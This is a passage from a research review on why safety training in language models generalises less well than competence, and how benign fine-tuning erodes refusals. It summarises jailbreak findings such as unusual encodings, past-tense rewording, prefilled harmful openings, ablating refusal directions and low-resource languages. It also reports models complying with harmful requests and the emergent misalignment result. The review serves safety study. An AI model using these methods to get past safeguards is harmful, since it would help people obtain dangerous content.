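There is also evidence that text-only safety training can carry over to actions. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests, using training data with no tool calls, and then tested them with tools on 296 other harmful behaviours. The share of requests that led to a harmful call fell by 19.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 54.8 for Hermes 3 and 61.5 for Mistral Nemo 12B, and these models still used tools for harmless requests. The method was less successful on Llama 3.2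 3B, which made fewer harmful calls but also used tools less often on harmless requests, with its rate dropping to 80.7%. The researchers trained each model only once.

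## Why might safe behaviour generalise less far than competence?

*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* used paired measurements and found that, for most models, changing a prompt's form but not its meaning affected safety and general abilities unequally. The paper started from the expectation that the effects would be about equal if both drew on the same internal representations. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such a gap, ranging from the training data to the model's internal signals, and more than one can apply to the same failure.

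### Mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues attribute mismatched generalisation to the training data, since pretraining gives a model many abilities that the safety examples don't cover. If they are right, some failures should appear only once a model is capable enough to understand the prompt. They found such a failure in 2023, when they rewrote 32 harmful requests in an unusual text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo could understand little of them: 91% of its responses were unclear and 3% were unsafe. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and 34% of its responses were unsafe. When the requests were in plain English, each model responded unsafely to 3% of them. The researchers argue that larger models won't solve the problem on their own and may make it worse, since safety training has to cover every new ability. However, they had no access to the models' training data, so they had to assume that the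 safety examples contained nothing like these prompts.

Failures should also be most common where safety examples are scarcest. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, 2.1% of the training prompts concerned malware and cyberattacks. The harmful response rate for that category was 24.2% before the researchers changed the order of training and 3.8% afterwards. Having few examples may well be a risk, but how far a model generalises from them also depends on how it learns from them.

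It can be hard to tell whether a model lacked examples or misjudged the request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that models often failed to refuse harmful requests reworded in the past tense, and then tried the future tense. With 20 attempts per request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 53% of past-tense requests but only 5% of future-tense ones, while GPT-4o failed on 88% and 61% respectively. The safety data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, which would be mismatched generalisation. Or the models may treat questions about the past as more innocent, which they often are. OpenAI's o1 models seem to fit the second explanation. According to summaries of their reasoning, they recognised that a request might be harmful, then often answered because it referred to history.

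### A toy model of refusal

A small calculation shows how a model can learn its training examples perfectly and still fail on a reworded request. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose that a model computes

refusal score = a × harmful meaning + b × familiar wording − 1.2

and refuses when the score is above zero. Each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. "Familiar wording" means wording that resembles the harmful requests in the safety data.

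Now suppose every harmful training example has both cues and every harmless one has neither. Any two weights that add up to more than 1.2 fit these data perfectly, however the total is split between the cues. If the weights start out equal, training raises them equally, say to a = b = 1.

| Request | Score with a = b = 1 | Score with a = b = 1.5 | Score with a = 2, b = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
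| Harmful, familiar wording | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Harmful, reworded | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Harmless look-alike | −0.2 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| Ordinary harmless request | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

With both weights at 1, the model refuses the familiar harmful request but answers the reworded one. Raising both weights to 1.5 makes it refuse the reworded request, but also the harmless look-alike. The reworded request and the look-alike always get the same score while the weights are equal, so stronger training of the same kind can only replace one error with the other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw something similar when a higher share of refusals in the training data led to more over-refusal. To fix both errors, the training data must separate the cues by including reworded harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless look-alikes that it should answer. Training can then reach a = 2 and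 b = 0.

Some real training data contain few or no examples that separate the cues. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined data for guard models, which label other models' responses as safe or harmful. Among the responses to harmful prompts in one collection, WildGuardMix, no harmful response contained refusal wording. In another set, harmful responses with refusal wording made up 0.26%. All seven guard models with reported results sometimes changed their label from harmful to harmless when a harmful response opened with a refusal.

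Kim and Kim showed directly that a single word can make a chat model more likely to refuse. They trained versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests, adding a stock refusal only to requests that contained a chosen word, such as "drug" or "shoot". Each version then complied less often with harmless prompts containing its word, while its compliance with other harmless prompts hardly changed. Ordinary wording can also act as a cue. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* examined the wording that remains when the openly harmful parts of a training example are removed. Harmless requests that a model refused were closer to this wording in the model's internal activity than harmless requests it answered.

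Real models can still rely much more on harm than on wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) estimated rough equivalents of a and b by sorting existing prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they contained alarming words. A Qwen model refused every harmful request, with or without such words. In a test where refusals were less uniform, the model refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words, 59% of harmful requests without them, and 12% of harmless prompts with them. The estimated weights were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for alarming words, so harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 and alarming words by 1.7.

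That is good evidence that refusal is not just keyword matching. But both groups of harmful requests came from AdvBench, so even those without alarming words were direct requests in plain English. The weight of 0.55 applies to only one surface cue, and changing the language or format alters many others.

### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims conflict when a request is harmful, and Wei and colleagues call the resulting failures competing objectives. They trace the problem to the training objective. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human preferences, the objective also penalised moving away from the original model and rewarded predicting pretraining text. Safety training therefore involved a trade-off between safety and what the model had learned earlier.

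Competing objectives could explain why safety does worse than competence, because doing a task well usually requires the same response as following the instruction, while refusing does not. In the toy model, pressure to comply raises the threshold from 1.2. If it reaches 2.1, with both weights at 1, even the familiar harmful request scores −0.1 and gets an answer. Competing objectives can therefore cause failures on requests that closely resemble the safety data, if something else in the prompt adds enough pressure to comply.

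Wei and colleagues tested this by adding instructions that made an ordinary refusal hard to write. With these instructions, GPT-4 responded unsafely to 25% of their 32 requests, compared with 3% without them. When they reversed the instructions, it gave no unsafe responses. The reversed instructions were about as long and as odd as the originals, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result.

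A multiple-choice question can create the same conflict without any trickery, because the format calls for a letter and has no option to decline. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared formats using questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker for multiple-choice questions than for the open-ended questions the model refused. Qwen3 8B showed only a slight difference, measured on few examples. Mismatched generalisation could also explain the weaker signal, because safety data probably include few multiple-choice questions. Adding an option to decline could help separate the two explanations, because it removes the conflict but keeps the unfamiliar format.

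This explanation accounts less well for failures in other languages, because translating a request adds no instruction that competes with refusing. At most, the model's trained tendency to refuse is weaker in Swahili, while its tendency to help stays as strong.

### Shallow safety training

Another explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens a model writes, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A model that had only been pretrained could look almost as safe if its response began the same way. When the researchers started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful responses fell from 69% to 2% for the pretrained Llama 2 7B and from 85% to 1% for Gemma 7B.

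The reason is that pretraining has already taught the model what usually follows an apology. To produce refusals, safety training only has to make the apology likely. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(rest | request, first token).

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is still 1. Qi and colleagues found signs of this in the Llama and Gemma chat models. They compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of its pretrained version at every position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed much more in the first few tokens than later on.

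Neither instruction tuning nor reinforcement learning does much to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful response. People writing example responses for instruction tuning don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gets little practice in recovering from a harmful opening.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account in which training changes a model little where it already predicts the right token confidently. If the pretrained model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the parameters can affect the model's raw scores. For ε = 0.01, that limit is 0.14C. A model that can already finish a refusal therefore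 learns mostly from its opening.

In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token did rise sharply after the opening of a response. But Lyu and colleagues treat values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language, and at 0.5 the limit equals C, which guarantees nothing. The measurements therefore support the general idea better than they support the theorem. The idea also suggests why competence may be less shallow, since the steps of a worked solution are presumably harder to predict throughout. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) explains the concentration differently. It argues that early tokens receive more of the training signal because they influence every later prediction. This applies to harmless training data too, so it can't by itself explain a gap between safety and quality.

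Shallow safety training helps explain why failures are so complete, though not which prompts will cause them. If an unfamiliar prompt makes the opening refusal less likely, the model is unlikely to return to refusing later in the response. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat gave a harmful response 42% of the time. They then trained it further on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples, many of which began as a harmful answer and turned into a refusal. The rate fell to 3%, while the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. In a sense the original failure is also mismatched generalisation, since the original safety data presumably contained no half-written harmful answers.

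A model whose refusals are shallow may still recognise harm later in its response. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), internal signs that a model recognises harm grow clearer further into a harmful response. Researchers can detect these signs by reinserting the markers that open the assistant's turn, which also makes the model more likely to stop and refuse. A model can also decide whether to refuse at a different point in its output. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request before deciding whether to answer, and training mostly changes that assessment.

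### Refusal directions

At each step of its processing, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a refusal direction, researchers average these points over a set of harmful prompts and over a set of harmless ones, then subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing a single direction from chat models' internal activations largely disabled their refusals on 100 harmful instructions. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

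Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controlled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and requests too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them raised refusals and over-refusals in much the same way. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for details.

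Refusal seems to be more complex than a single direction in the model's activations, but still quite easy to turn up or down as a whole. This could make it more fragile than competence. A model either refuses or doesn't, so a slightly weaker signal can turn a refusal into a full answer, whereas the quality of an essay can decline gradually. Refusal can also fail without any loss of knowledge. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, removing the refusal direction left the model's probability of choosing the correct letter essentially unchanged.

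Zhao, Huang and colleagues report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that recognising harm and refusing are also separate inside the model. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's internal states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, but a few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. When the model answered a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the instruction still grouped with those for other harmful requests.

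Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two signals had different effects by asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal usually left it unchanged. *HARC* (2026) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five model families, and reported that some attacks weaken the refusal signal while others weaken the harmfulness signal.

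A model can therefore fail on an unfamiliar prompt because it doesn't recognise the harm or because recognising it doesn't lead to a refusal. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, looked for both failures in 18 languages. In their account, much as in the toy model, the model refuses if its activity along the refusal direction passes a threshold. Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% of translated harmful requests in the languages with the most training data, such as Spanish, and over 70% in the two groups of languages with less.

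In the better of these two groups, which includes Hindi and Swahili, a simple classifier could still separate harmful from harmless prompts using the model's internal activity, scoring at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model often failed to refuse even though its internal activity contained this information. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance in the later stages of processing. In the toy model, this is like giving a harmful request a value of 0.5 for harmful meaning instead of 1. The toy model's score is then −0.2, even with a = 2 and b = 0.

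The classifier's success may overstate how well the models recognised harm. The researchers made the harmless prompts by replacing the harmful phrases, so a classifier could do well just by detecting them. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post, warns that directions like these can pick up superficial cues, and that high scores on familiar data can hide this.

### Training that selects a conditional rule

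Training can also make behaviour worse outside the training data. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a case in which this happens to competence. They treat a model as a mixture of policies, each with its own way of responding to different kinds of prompt:

π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x).

Here wᵢ is the weight on policy i, x is the prompt and y is the response. If training adjusts only the weights, it favours the policies that earn the most reward on the training prompts, regardless of what they do on other prompts.

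The researchers first taught Gemma 3 1B two policies for school science questions. One policy answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. The model followed each about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but on the same questions labelled B it fell from 40% to zero. The model had not forgotten the science, because the result reversed when they trained it on questions labelled B instead. The same happened with models of up to 27 billion parameters and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels.

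For safety, the interesting case is a tie. "Refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in ordinary English" earn the same reward if all the safety prompts are in ordinary English. Barzdukas and colleagues worked out what happens to tied policies in a simplified version of the training. If policies i and j both earn the highest reward r*, and the average reward is R, their weights change so that

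d/dt ln(wᵢ / wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R).

The right-hand side is positive if policy i starts with more weight and the average is still below the maximum, so training increases the lead of whichever policy started with more weight. If pretraining gives the narrow rule more weight than the general one, safety training will widen that gap. Nobody knows which rule has more weight in real models.

Fixing failures one at a time may not prevent new ones. In another experiment, the policies answered questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refused those labelled with later years. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then 2026 improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. Similarly, a developer who adds refusals for each newly discovered kind of prompt could find that the model still fails on the next kind.

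These demonstrations show what can happen, but Barzdukas and colleagues do not expect natural failures to look much like them. They put the policies into the model themselves, and none of the policies included a general rule that the model could have followed instead. The mechanism would produce a safety–quality gap only if more competing rules fit the safety data equally well than fit other training data, which seems likely because safety data are much narrower.

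### When safety carries over well

A good objection to all these accounts is that if a model represents meaning in much the same way across languages or formats, a refusal learned in one should work in the others without separate examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found strong evidence of this in 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and with 2% to 4% in German, French, Spanish, Italian and Dutch. Removing the refusal direction computed from English prompts greatly increased compliance in the other languages as well. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had the same effect.

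That is hard to reconcile with a narrow rule such as "refuse harmful requests in English". However, the same model complied with 25% of the requests in Japanese, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to models separating harmful and harmless prompts less well outside English. They argue that the refusal mechanism is shared across languages but receives a weaker signal from non-English prompts.

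In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested how well the refusal direction found in English works in three languages with less training data, using Qwen2.5 14B. The second column below shows how often the model complied with harmful requests, and the third shows the rate after she strengthened that direction.

| Language | Compliance | With the English direction strengthened |
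| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.9% | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% |

Results for Belarusian, which is close to Russian, were much like those for English. The direction computed from English prompts still had a large effect in Bashkir and Tajik, so the model had some ability to refuse in these languages, even though the requests themselves rarely triggered it. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts did not reliably affect refusals in any language. Ivanova concludes that refusal directions can be more or less universal across languages.

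Her figures don't show whether safety fell further than competence. She counted every response that wasn't a refusal as compliance, even a confused or useless one, and didn't test how well the model understood Tajik. Strengthening a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so the lower compliance rates aren't evidence that the model could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

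Safety can carry over in agent tasks too. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained a model to stay within an overall allowance when breaking the limit would have been profitable. On 24 new tasks, the model also broke the rules less often when the permission was worded differently, or when each account had its own limit that the model could not transfer to another. The model still used more generous limits when it had them, so it had not simply become more cautious. It seems to have learned something about permission in general, which is the kind of rule safety training aims for.

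### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations predict that adding refusals in the new form to the training data will help, so finding that it helps does little to distinguish them. Other tests could distinguish them better.

| Observation | What it would support |
| --- | --- |
| Asked separately, the model can't tell that the request is harmful | A failure of understanding, with no special weakness in safety |
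| It recognises the harm, but refuses only after training on refusals in that form | Mismatched generalisation |
| It refuses in the same unfamiliar format once the prompt allows it to decline | Competing objectives |
| It responds safely if the first few words are a refusal, but otherwise hardly ever turns back | Shallow safety training |
| More safety training on familiar requests makes unfamiliar ones less safe | Selection of a conditional rule |

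The table does not include refusal directions because they describe how a refusal happens inside a model, regardless of why the model learned to refuse some prompts and not others.

The first test matters most for the safety–quality gap, because a model that doesn't understand a request well enough to recognise the harm has failed in competence as well as safety. In the rewritten-text experiments, Llama 3 8B must have understood many of the requests it answered unsafely, because restating them in plain English first made it much safer. Zhao and colleagues found another case in a Qwen2 model, with harmful requests that used persuasion to get past its refusals. A detector based on the model's own harmfulness signal classified 75% of these requests correctly, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. In Yoruba and Zulu, where the harmfulness signal seems to weaken, models may need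 to understand the language better before their safety can improve.

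## What happens to safety when a chat model is fine-tuned again on harmless data?

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model again, for example to make it a better maths tutor or to match the tone of their customer service. Researchers call this benign fine-tuning when the new data contain nothing harmful. In many experiments, it has made models much less safe, even though none of the new examples shows the model helping with anything harmful.

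### The first experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024, first posted in 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary instruction sets for one pass through the data. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored 5.

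| Model | Training data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Safety fell more in some of the 11 categories than in others, and it fell further when the training changed the model's parameters more aggressively. To explain the loss, Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may work against training it to decline.

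Stray harmful examples in the data probably don't fully explain the loss of safety. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked a cleaned version of Alpaca with an automated judge, which flagged only 0.6% of the examples. Fraser and colleagues' models also became less safe, even with safety-related questions removed from the data.

Adding safety examples to the new data only partly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 250, 500 and 1,000 examples from Bianchi's dataset mixed into Alpaca, the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still about four times the original 5.5%. Qi and colleagues had expected some shortfall, because OpenAI's original safety training was more elaborate than a few hundred refusals.

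Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data may make it less safe without making it more useful. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, repeated the Alpaca experiment with Llama and found that the model did not get better at following instructions.

### Does quality fall as well?

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured safety and quality before and after the same fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples and tested safety with the requests that Qi's team had collected. Some runs trained all of a model's parameters. Others used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small set of added ones.

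| Model and training | Unsafe responses | MMLU (general knowledge) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, original | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All parameters, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All parameters, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, original | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All parameters, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| All parameters, 5,000 examples | 57.9% | 50.6% |
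| LoRA, 100 examples | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Fine-tuning all parameters on 100 examples reduced safety much more than quality in both models, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds. Qwen lost 56 points of safety and less than 5 points on MMLU. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score had dropped to 28%, little better than guessing, but its unsafe response rate was slightly lower than after 100. Most of the safety loss came early, before most of the quality loss.

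The 100-example runs updated the parameters only about 25 times, so a loss of nearly 14 points on MMLU suggests that the training settings were harsh. The LoRA results are better evidence of what careful fine-tuning does. With 100 examples, neither model became less safe. With 5,000, Llama lost 39 points on safety but only 3 on MMLU, while Qwen's unsafe response rate rose by less than 2 points.

Guo and colleagues averaged their results over two training runs. Safety scores can vary by several points between runs, but that is far too little to explain the largest of these changes.

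Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. The researchers trained copies of Llama on 256 or 10,000 extra safety examples, which lowered the unsafe response rate to 0%. Fine-tuning all parameters on 100 harmless examples then raised the rates to 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively. A perfect safety score before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model will still be safe afterwards.

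### Arithmetic, and harmful requests that look like it

Lyu and colleagues looked for a way to teach a chat model a new skill without making it less safe. They focused on the prompt template, the fixed text and markers that a developer puts around each user's message. Meta's recommended template for Llama 2 Chat included a paragraph telling the model to be helpful, respectful and safe. Developers normally use the same template during fine-tuning and deployment, because a mismatch might make the model worse at its task.

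The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using several templates. These included Meta's safety template, a plain template with only the markers for a user's message, and one that added the wording Alpaca's developers had used.

They then wrote 100 harmful requests in the style of the training problems. Each began like an arithmetic question about prices or quantities and ended by asking for a social media post that encouraged something dangerous. For some runs they also added 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi's dataset to the training data. The last two columns show the share of maths-style harmful requests that the model answered unsafely.

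| Template in training | Template in use | Maths accuracy | Unsafe | Unsafe, with safety examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | Safety | 6.5% | 0% | – |
| Safety | Safety | 33.5% | 38% | 12% |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4% | 22% | 14% |
| Alpaca | Alpaca | 33.1% | 41% | 13% |
| Plain | Safety | 30.0% | 5% | 4% |
| Alpaca | Safety | 21.8% | 1% | 1% |

The maths accuracy comes from the runs without safety examples. When the safety template was present in both training and use, adding the safety examples reduced unsafe responses to requests that looked like arithmetic from 38% to 12%. The same model gave unsafe responses to none of the direct requests in AdvBench and 2.5% of those in DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests from categories where fine-tuned models often fail. The safety examples were also direct requests, so their protection extended only partly to requests that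 looked like arithmetic.

Without safety examples, models trained and used with the plain or the safety template also did worst on the maths-style requests. With the Alpaca template, the model did slightly worse on DirectHarm4 (46%) than on the maths-style requests (41%).

Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without the safety template and restoring it when the model is used. This reduced unsafe responses to the maths-style requests to between 1% and 5%, with or without safety examples. The model trained with the plain template kept most of its improvement in maths, while the one trained with the Alpaca template was safer but lost about a third of its accuracy.

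All 100 requests were for much the same harm, and each rate comes from a single training run. The difference between 12% and 4% could be due to chance, but the difference between 38% and 5% is far too large for that.

The approach worked on other models to varying degrees. GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on the same problems with the safety template, answered 27% of DirectHarm4 requests unsafely. When it was trained with the plain template and then used with the safety template, the rate was 4.5%, and maths accuracy was less than a percentage point lower. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the same change reduced the rate only from 48% to 19%.

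### Why the mismatch helps

A likely explanation is that the safety text loses its effect if it appears in the training examples. A direct answer follows every arithmetic problem, so putting the safety text before each problem repeatedly trains the model to simply answer after that text.

The results for Llama on DirectHarm4 fit this explanation well. Before fine-tuning, the model was safer with the safety template than with the plain one. Fine-tuning with the safety template turned it into a cue to answer, and the model then responded unsafely to 18.1% of requests with the safety template and 6.8% with the plain one.

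If the developer leaves the warning out of training, the model still learns arithmetic but isn't trained to ignore the warning. Adding it back when the model is used can then restore much of the earlier caution. The model must then combine a skill it learned under one template with behaviour it associates with another, and Lyu and colleagues say that how it does this is not well understood.

The benefit seems to come from keeping safety instructions out of the training examples, because a mismatch between the templates used in training and afterward does not help by itself. When the researchers trained Llama with the plain template and used it with Alpaca's, it answered 20.5% of DirectHarm4 requests unsafely, compared with 11.0% when both templates were plain. Training with one safety text and using a different one also left the model noticeably less safe.

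### Matching the style of the training data

Style can have a similar effect to the arithmetic format. Xiao and colleagues first tested chat models without further fine-tuning. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and cut each down to its harmful core, so that a request for a list of dangerous substances became just the name of the substances. Of 36 models, 32 gave more unsafe responses to the full requests than to the shortened ones. Some of this difference may have little to do with style, because a bare phrase doesn't ask for anything specific and a model can easily give a harmless reply.

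Their training experiment is more convincing. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, either all for lists or all for poems. The model became less safe overall, and unsafe responses increased most when harmful requests called for the style used in training. Mixing in instructions with no particular style removed much of this increase. Training on naturally varied styles reduced safety the least.

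As a remedy, the researchers propose adding the 50 style-matched safety examples that had already worked for lists and poems. They compared this with other protections in six styles, training Llama on 10,000 instructions in each style. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests written in the training style.

| Style | No protection | 50 ordinary safety examples | Safety prompt in use only | 50 matching safety examples |
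| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | +2.0 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | +11.2 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | +17.2 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | +31.0 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −26.8 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −4.0 | −8.4 |

Only the matching examples kept the model at least as safe as before in every style. With them, the model's win rate against GPT-4o on harmless requests still rose in each style, and the gain was only slightly smaller than with no protection, by at most 3.3 points.

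The safety prompt, which follows the method of Lyu and colleagues, was less reliable here. It helped Llama in every style, but Llama's unsafe response rate still rose substantially for news stories and legal documents. For Qwen2.5 3B fine-tuned on Dolly, the unsafe response rate rose by 37.6 points with the safety prompt and by 29.5 without it.

Matching the safety examples to the new data seems to matter most when those data are narrow. With Dolly, which has many styles, ordinary safety examples did nearly as well as matching ones. Llama's unsafe response rate rose by 41.6 points after fine-tuning on Dolly with no protection, but fell by 3.7 points with ordinary examples and by 4.5 with matching ones.

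### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the model able to recognise harm but disrupts the step that turns recognition into refusal. They call this step safety routing and place it in the last layers of the network.

Researchers followed refusals through Llama's network by converting its internal state after each layer into scores for the next token. After Llama was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, the scores for words that begin a refusal still rose in the middle and late layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended up higher.

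The researchers also copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This is weak evidence of where in the network the problem began, because a model computes its next token directly from that state. Copying it should restore nearly all of the original behaviour wherever the problem began.

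A third piece of evidence concerns how easily small changes to the parameters affect a refusal. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which describes how that log-probability responds to each parameter. A small change d in the parameters then changes the log-probability by about g · d. Averaged over many harmful requests, the square of this change is

dᵀFd, where F is the average of ggᵀ.

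The largest eigenvalue of F, which the researchers call sharpness, is the greatest average squared change that a step of length one can produce. In one part of the final layer, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals after fine-tuning, but only about 1.2-fold for correct answers to science questions.

Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning makes the route to refusal fragile. But gradients tend to be larger where a model is less confident, so sharpness would probably have risen even if fine-tuning had made refusals unlikely for some other reason. The rise in sharpness may therefore be a result of refusals becoming unlikely, not the cause.

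The best evidence that the model still recognises harm is how quickly its safety returned. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples were enough to bring the unsafe response rate back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. In the model that had received 10,000 extra safety examples, starting each response with a refusal cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training, which one would expect if safety training is shallow. The rapid recovery may have come with over-refusal, though.

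Some researchers had attributed the damage to a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least. When they chose the examples using one measure of conflict, the original Llama gave unsafe responses to 52.7% of harmful requests after training, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. Conflicting examples make the damage worse, but the damage can occur without them.

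### When the model learns to stop refusing

Wang and colleagues looked at how the model would have responded to the training prompts before fine-tuning. If it would have refused a harmless prompt and the training example answers it normally, the training pushes the model from refusing to answering. When this change carries over to harmful requests, they call it safety offset learning.

They tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B with four sets of 100 harmless examples. The sets had the same answers and differed only in the wording of the prompts. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in the four sets. After training, the average harmfulness of its responses to AdvBench, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. The more prompts the model had to learn not to refuse, the less safe it became, although the researchers trained on each set only once.

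The effect also depended on what else the model could learn from the examples. Another experiment used two training sets whose prompts the model had initially refused at similar rates, 94% and 91%. The model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests after training on the first set and 69% after training on the second. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a superficial pattern in the first set, which let the model learn a narrow exception and keep refusing other requests. They argue that without such a pattern, the model had to change its refusals more generally.

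This could be a problem for developers who try to reduce over-refusal, since they may well train a model on harmless prompts that it wrongly refused. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that such training should also include harmful requests paired with refusals.

Ordinary harmless data had almost no effect in the same study. In the matched experiment's control, which used the original Alpaca prompts, the harmfulness score was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after. The control used LoRA, and Guo and colleagues also found no loss of safety with LoRA at that scale. They measured the 75.4% after training the same model on 100 Alpaca examples without LoRA. Benign fine-tuning can therefore do great damage or almost none, depending on how much the training is allowed to change the model.

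### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment can follow fine-tuning on data that are bad in only one narrow respect. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming, including advice that would lead users to electrocute themselves. The journal version of their paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

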